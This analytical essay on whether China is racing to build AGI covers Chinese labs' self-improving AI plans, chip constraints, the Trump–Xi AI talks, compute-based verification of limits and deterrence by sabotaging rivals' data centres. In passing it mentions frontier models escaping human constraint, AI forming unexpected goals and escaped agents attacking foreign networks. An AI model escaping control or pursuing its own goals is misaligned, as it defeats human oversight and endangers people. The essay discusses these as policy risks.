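Several Chinese companies are much more explicit about wanting to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI", and *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that confirmed his ambition. The chief executive of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. But Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI, and Ren Zhengfei of Huawei thinks China should use AI to solve practical problems.

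Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has the most detailed public plan. In a July 2026 letter, its founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend two years on AI that can do long tasks, teams of agents that run themselves, models that train themselves completely, and safety. Investors, not the government, are funding this attempt at self-improving AI. Two days before the letter, Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares, and it intends to spend the money by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026).

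Talk of self-improving AI has spread quickly, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers described five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). Thompson describes their "L5" as AI that could govern its own improvement without human intervention. Tang then called self-improvement a critical route to AGI but warned that it would make human oversight harder (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

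Some companies were already doing similar work without using the term. Qian reports that MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that fed records of its agents' work back into training, and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this as research that would help meet AI Plus targets. A programme to automate AI research can therefore look like ordinary industrial policy, even when nobody is hiding it.

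Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, but see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to solve the hard problems of safety and security, and plan to adopt the solutions. That plan would be dangerous if a Chinese company reached self-improving AI before the Americans had any solutions to adopt. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, who has a plan for superintelligence, is an exception.

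### How a shortage of chips shapes the research

A company with few chips has to get more from each one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, or less than 4%, which greatly reduces the computing power needed to run it. American companies use the same technique, but it is especially valuable where chips are scarce. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking after its release in July.

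Qian thinks the shortage also affects what Chinese researchers believe about AGI. Many leading American researchers expect AI to speed up its own development by writing code and running experiments, which takes enormous computing power. Many Chinese researchers, by contrast, expect AGI to need a body. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, describes a process in which engineers build a model that understands language and images and can predict what will happen in the physical world, then connect it to a robot. The robot acts, the model learns from the results, and the cycle repeats.

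Such a loop would be slow, because a robot cannot practise picking up a cup a million times overnight the way a program can repeat a calculation. But it would favour China, which has a strong robotics industry, and give the country time to make better chips. Qian suspects that these advantages are part of its appeal, and that the American theory appeals to American companies because they have the chips. If the Americans are right, the Chinese approach could leave China far behind. Chinese companies seem to be hedging, since Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are also working hard on coding agents.

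A shortage of chips cannot fully explain why China has not concentrated its AI computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each. Their owners spread them over many small data centres and left many of them underused. A government that urgently wanted superintelligence could have tried to combine them into large clusters.

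### The armed forces

China's military wants to use AI in war. Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, reports that the country's five-year plan emphasises AI, drones and autonomous systems as part of a shift to "intelligentised" warfare. A state could pursue all of this without wanting to build superintelligent AI.

Fear of the United States is easier to find in the writing of China's security minister than in the country's economic plans. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed the technology contest between great powers among six threats to China. According to Trivium China (2026), he wrote that the use of AI in the war between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown its "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilisation. American and Israeli forces had used AI to help choose targets and make decisions, among other things. This is good evidence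 that American military AI gives China a reason to build its own, but Chen was describing weapons that already exist, not superintelligent AI.

### Is China racing to AGI?

ChinaTalk's article, written in early 2025, is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer points to the Politburo's use of the term AGI, the Bank of China's trillion yuan, and Liang's meetings with Xi Jinping and the premier, Li Qiang. The Skeptic replies that hardware companies had better seats than DeepSeek at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's next work report mentioned phones and computers with AI but not a push for AGI. ChinaTalk thinks the Skeptic has the better case, especially about the government. It found no national project and no sign that senior leaders expected AGI soon.

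Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese companies are competing to make AI efficient, get people to use it and put it into machines. Its author, Kyle Chan, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI" (Chan, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that China's leaders care more about AI than about any other technology but, unlike Americans, do not treat each advance as a step towards AGI.

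Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagrees. Its *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* describes general AI as a key strategic goal of research in both countries, and calls for closer scrutiny of Chinese work on approaches other than language models, which anyone watching only for huge clusters could miss. Qian adds that speeches and plans that don't mention AGI are a poor guide to what laboratories are doing, because they have little reason to use the word.

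Chinese leaders have at least heard the case for AGI. In April 2025, Professor Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at a meeting chaired by Xi. Zheng thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and adapt to the physical and social world. Qian describes the government as curious about AGI but not committed to it.

The budgets and targets favour Chan's view of the government. The other view is strongest when applied to the laboratories, where the evidence has changed most since ChinaTalk's debate. Chinese companies now have money and deadlines for building AI that trains itself, and the government has not stopped them.

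### The essay in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

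According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean only a burst of progress, though the sentence about unexpected goals suggests that Qing Yuan meant it in the more alarming sense.

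The rest of the essay offers little support for a halt. Qing Yuan wants countries to draw red lines and keep AI under human control, but also to leave industry room to experiment. Cooperation would begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing Yuan also blames "individual countries", which plainly means the United States above all, for export controls and exclusive clubs.

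The call for human control was already official policy. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi said in July that AI must always remain "under human control". But Qing Yuan quotes no passage from Xi that mentions human survival. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have been thinking of foreign readers. If so, the meeting was not their only reason, because Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage on the journal's website on 27 November.

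The essay is therefore good evidence that people are allowed to discuss this danger in the party's most important journal, but weak evidence that the leadership has decided to act on it. The state-run China Daily had already gone further in February, when it published *Superintelligence development* (2026), a conversation between a *People's Daily* commentator and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It concluded that it was better "to slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. The government has not adopted that advice as policy either.

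### New laws and export controls

The Chinese government has more power over its AI companies than the American government has over its own. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before offering it to the public. A government desperate to win a race would probably not have made Baidu wait. However, these rules control what companies release, and a company can train a more powerful model without releasing it.

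On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Standards that covered training could let officials stop a dangerous project before it was finished, but they could also require only paperwork. The agency did not promise to limit how capable AI could become.

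China has also begun to guard its technology. In July regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, Popa (2026) reported that Tang had argued publicly that openness made AI more secure. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences.

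A government that expected the first superintelligence to dominate the world would hardly make it easy for companies to give their best models away, as these exemptions do. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released models in 2026 that anyone, including their American competitors, can download. But a country that is behind has less to lose by sharing, and the ministry could tighten the rules if Chinese companies took the lead.

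China's behaviour fits part of the permitting claim, since its companies are openly pursuing AGI and the government lets them. There is much less evidence that rivalry is why it does. Officials would be reluctant to stop these companies even if the United States had no AI industry, because they want economic growth, face a shrinking workforce and have AI Plus targets to meet.

### What a secret programme would look like

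All this evidence is public, and the Soviet biological weapons programme showed how much a government can hide inside civilian institutions. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would still leave traces, though each could have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | How outsiders might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A huge new cluster of chips | Satellite images of buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | An ordinary cloud data centre |
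| Officials divert chips to one project | Companies face shortages and higher rental prices | Tighter American export controls |
| Leading researchers join the project | They stop publishing and going to conferences | Their employer wants to protect its methods |
| The state takes over the best models | Companies stop releasing them openly | They want to charge for them |
| Leaders prepare for a national effort | Speeches and budgets change | A new industrial policy |

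The missing researchers may be the most useful clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

Electricity is another clue. Zhou describes a 75-megawatt data centre in Finland that can hold 60,000 AI chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need 125 megawatts and a million would need 1,250 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Satellites could find a site of that size, but a programme that used parts of many commercial data centres would be harder to find. A programme that started from a stolen American model would also be harder to find, because it could skip much of the training.

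The lack of such signs is weaker evidence if outsiders would be unlikely to see them. Suppose an analyst initially gives a 10% chance that China has a secret programme. If such a programme would be 80% likely to leave visible signs, finding none lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would be only 20% likely, the chance falls only to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but China has been making the second case more realistic. Jonah Victor describes a "thickening information fog" around the country in an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reprinted in part in China Heritage's *Watching China Watching*.

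The Chinese government is unlikely to be running a secret AI project on the scale of the leading American companies. Such a project would have to take a large share of China's scarce chips from companies that need them, and those companies were still releasing strong models in the summer of 2026. Outsiders can be much less confident that no state or military laboratory is secretly working on self-improving AI with a few thousand chips. They know least about what Xi and his colleagues privately believe, which could change before satellite images showed any new construction.

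## Whether rivals can hold each other back

Two governments could want superintelligence and still never build it, because they agreed to stop or because each threatened to wreck the other's project. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to tell each other about accidents, but they had announced no limit on how powerful AI may become.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

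Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Trump said they also discussed guardrails for AI. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the summit's new channels for dialogue would achieve.

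AI was more prominent when Xi visited Washington in September. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency reported only that the two sides had talked about issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system*, 2026). On the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded more cautious, saying the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). But he named no limit that China would accept, so the two positions may have been closer than they sounded.

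Each government then published its own record, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both records include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

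The channel was still mostly a plan that autumn. A week after the summit, the United States had yet to propose the alert system, according to Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel would not stop either country from building the next model, but it could prevent a war. If an American company's AI agents escaped and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might persuade Chinese leaders that the US government had not ordered the attack.

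The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not its definition. The official Chinese account gives less reason to think they agreed on anything specific. In Xinhua's Russian-language report, Xi only calls on the two countries to coordinate more, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. The same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump could consistently want a private understanding with Xi while opposing global rules, but so far he has been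 clear only about opposing global rules.

Bessent announced the most specific result on American television the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his account, which is the American side's. Xi had already accepted a narrower version in 2024, when he and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wider promise restricts how the two governments use AI in war, but either could build superintelligence without breaking it. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

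In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House papers, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe. But she said they have also declared AI vital to global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The 2026 meetings support her view. However, neither leader is publicly known to have offered a limit that would bind both countries, so the meetings did not test whether Trump would refuse one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

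### What a limit would have to check

If both leading states see the choice as a stag hunt, each would keep a promise to hold back as long as it could see the other doing the same. Inspectors cannot measure how close a laboratory is to superintelligence, so they would have to track the resources it needs, which today means a very large number of advanced chips.

California's safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might manage 40% of that in practice. A company with 100,000 of these chips would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ calculations, and one with 1,000 about eight years. A government that knew where all the large groups of chips were would know where anybody could train such a model.

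Outsiders can already find big data centres by satellite, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so sales records show where most of them went. Chips that inspectors know about are fairly easy to police. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned project. If inspectors could tell what a chip had been used for, checking 3,000 at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000.

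Unregistered chips are a much bigger problem. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be more than enough for the month-long training run. China also makes its own chips. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying Chinese companies have ordered few Nvidia H200s because they are trying to build a domestic supply. He thinks they are "many years behind", but inspectors would still need access to Chinese chip factories as well as American sales records.

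They would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The company would later show how it had trained its models to inspectors, who would rerun small parts of the training to check that the results matched the records. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggested the cruder method of building chips that can exchange data quickly only with a small, fixed set of others. This would hinder the training of large models, which requires thousands of chips to share data constantly, but companies could still use the chips to answer customers' questions. Neither method is in general use, and it would take years to replace the chips that companies already own.

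Limits on training would also miss part of the danger. An intelligence explosion could begin with a model that is already trained, if copies of it do AI research, and that work looks much like serving customers when viewed from outside the data centre. An agreement to prevent it would have to cover what companies use their models for, which means letting inspectors see some of the companies' most valuable secrets.

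### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, the number of chips needed to match the month-long run would fall quickly:

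| Years after the agreement | Chips needed for the same result in a month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 12,500 |
| 4 | 1,560 |
| 6 | 195 |
| 8 | 24 |

Satellites can find a site with 100,000 chips, but 24 chips would fit in a cupboard. The estimate of 24 is uncertain. If the number of chips needed halved every 14 months, the slow end of the range that Ho and colleagues considered likely, the run would still take about 860 chips after eight years. Progress might also slow under an agreement, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so these figures show how fast a limit could weaken, but not when somebody could get past it.

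Negotiators could lower the limit every year, but it would eventually restrict universities and hospitals. They could also ban research into better algorithms. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, would do both to some extent. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, require monitoring of groups of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, and restrict some research. The research ban would be the hardest to enforce because a researcher can work out an algorithm on paper. An agreement based on chips would therefore delay superintelligence for years, perhaps long enough to learn how to control it, but not indefinitely.

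### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* that does not depend on trust or a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It works like this:

1. One state learns that a rival is about to let AI take over AI research at full speed.
2. It concludes that it cannot accept either likely result. If the rival keeps control of the AI, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.
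3. It therefore sabotages the project before it succeeds. It might start by secretly corrupting the training, go on to attack the power supply or cooling, and bomb the data centre if nothing else worked.
4. The rival expects this, so it sees no point in starting.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are easy to damage. They want governments to make the threat more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities, and letting others verify that ordinary AI work is harmless.

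Katzke and Futerman describe much the same attack as a danger for any country that races, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope the prospect of it will keep anyone from racing. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, rivalry could restrain companies rather than protect them, contrary to the permitting claim. A president who believed that China would bomb an American data centre rather than let a company automate AI research would have a strong reason to stop the company.

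There is little sign yet that rivals are holding each other back. METR found that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, but China is not publicly known to have sabotaged the company or threatened to. Chinese leaders may not regard that speed-up as dangerous, or they may not know how to respond. Secret sabotage is also possible, but a threat cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

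### Would the threat work?

Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to a visible attack, but a state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI has to act before the AI is powerful, when the evidence is still unclear. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers. He points out that DeepSeek's progress surprised people who were tracking chips, and that a state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

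Governments could often attack harmless projects by mistake, even with good spies. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is about to set off an intelligence explosion, and a spy agency identifies 90% of those but raises a false alarm about 10% of the others. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly bomb data centres that posed no special danger.

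Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, because employees carry phones and discuss their work on ordinary messaging software, and many people would know about a project that large. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered later critics by arguing that deterrence can work even if the line that would provoke an attack isn't perfectly clear, as it did in the Cold War. This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, since a government unsure where the line is may stay well back from it. The argument is weaker against the problem of false alarms, because a government may be attacked even if it has stayed well back.

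Sabotage might also fail. A company can keep copies of its models in several places, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and carried on. If each attack set an AI project back four months, saboteurs would need three successes a year to keep it from advancing. A state could also bury its data centres or spread the work among many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that to take years and to be visible, which would let rivals act before the defences were finished. But those rivals would be attacking a building site, with even less evidence of danger than a working project would give.

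The most serious objection is that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this among other doubts in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states would begin with secret, limited attacks, and that keeping data centres away from cities would reduce deaths if the attacks escalated. This answer helps only if the limited attacks work. If they fail, the attacker has to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it continue, and the rival may guess that the attacker will back down.

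The threat of attack therefore seems too unreliable to prevent superintelligence by itself. It could make an agreement more attractive, because a government that fears an attack has a reason to let inspectors in. But it also gives that government a reason to hide its chips, since a rival could use the list of data centres given to inspectors to choose targets.

### If the two leaders stopped

If the United States and China both stopped trying to build superintelligent AI, a third country would have more reason to try, because it would no longer face the two strongest competitors, but it would mostly lack the means for the next few years. Countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. Most of the best chips also depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so the United States and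 its partners could cut off new supplies.

The United Arab Emirates, for example, has money, energy and plans for a huge data centre, but needs American permission to fill it with American chips. France would be harder to threaten because it has nuclear weapons, plentiful electricity and a leading AI company, Mistral, but it also buys its chips from Nvidia. China would have some influence too. Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. If the United States and China worked together, they would be much more persuasive than either alone, as the United States and the Soviet Union were when they promoted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

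Third countries would gain on the two leaders over time. Strong open-weight models are already on computers all over the world, and no agreement could recall them. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues found, a country with 2% of the leaders' computing power could, in just under four years, match the last models the leaders trained. It would probably take longer, because the leaders' own researchers would no longer be making most of the improvements. The two governments could start alone, but they would need to bring in the countries that make or own large numbers of chips before their lead ran out.
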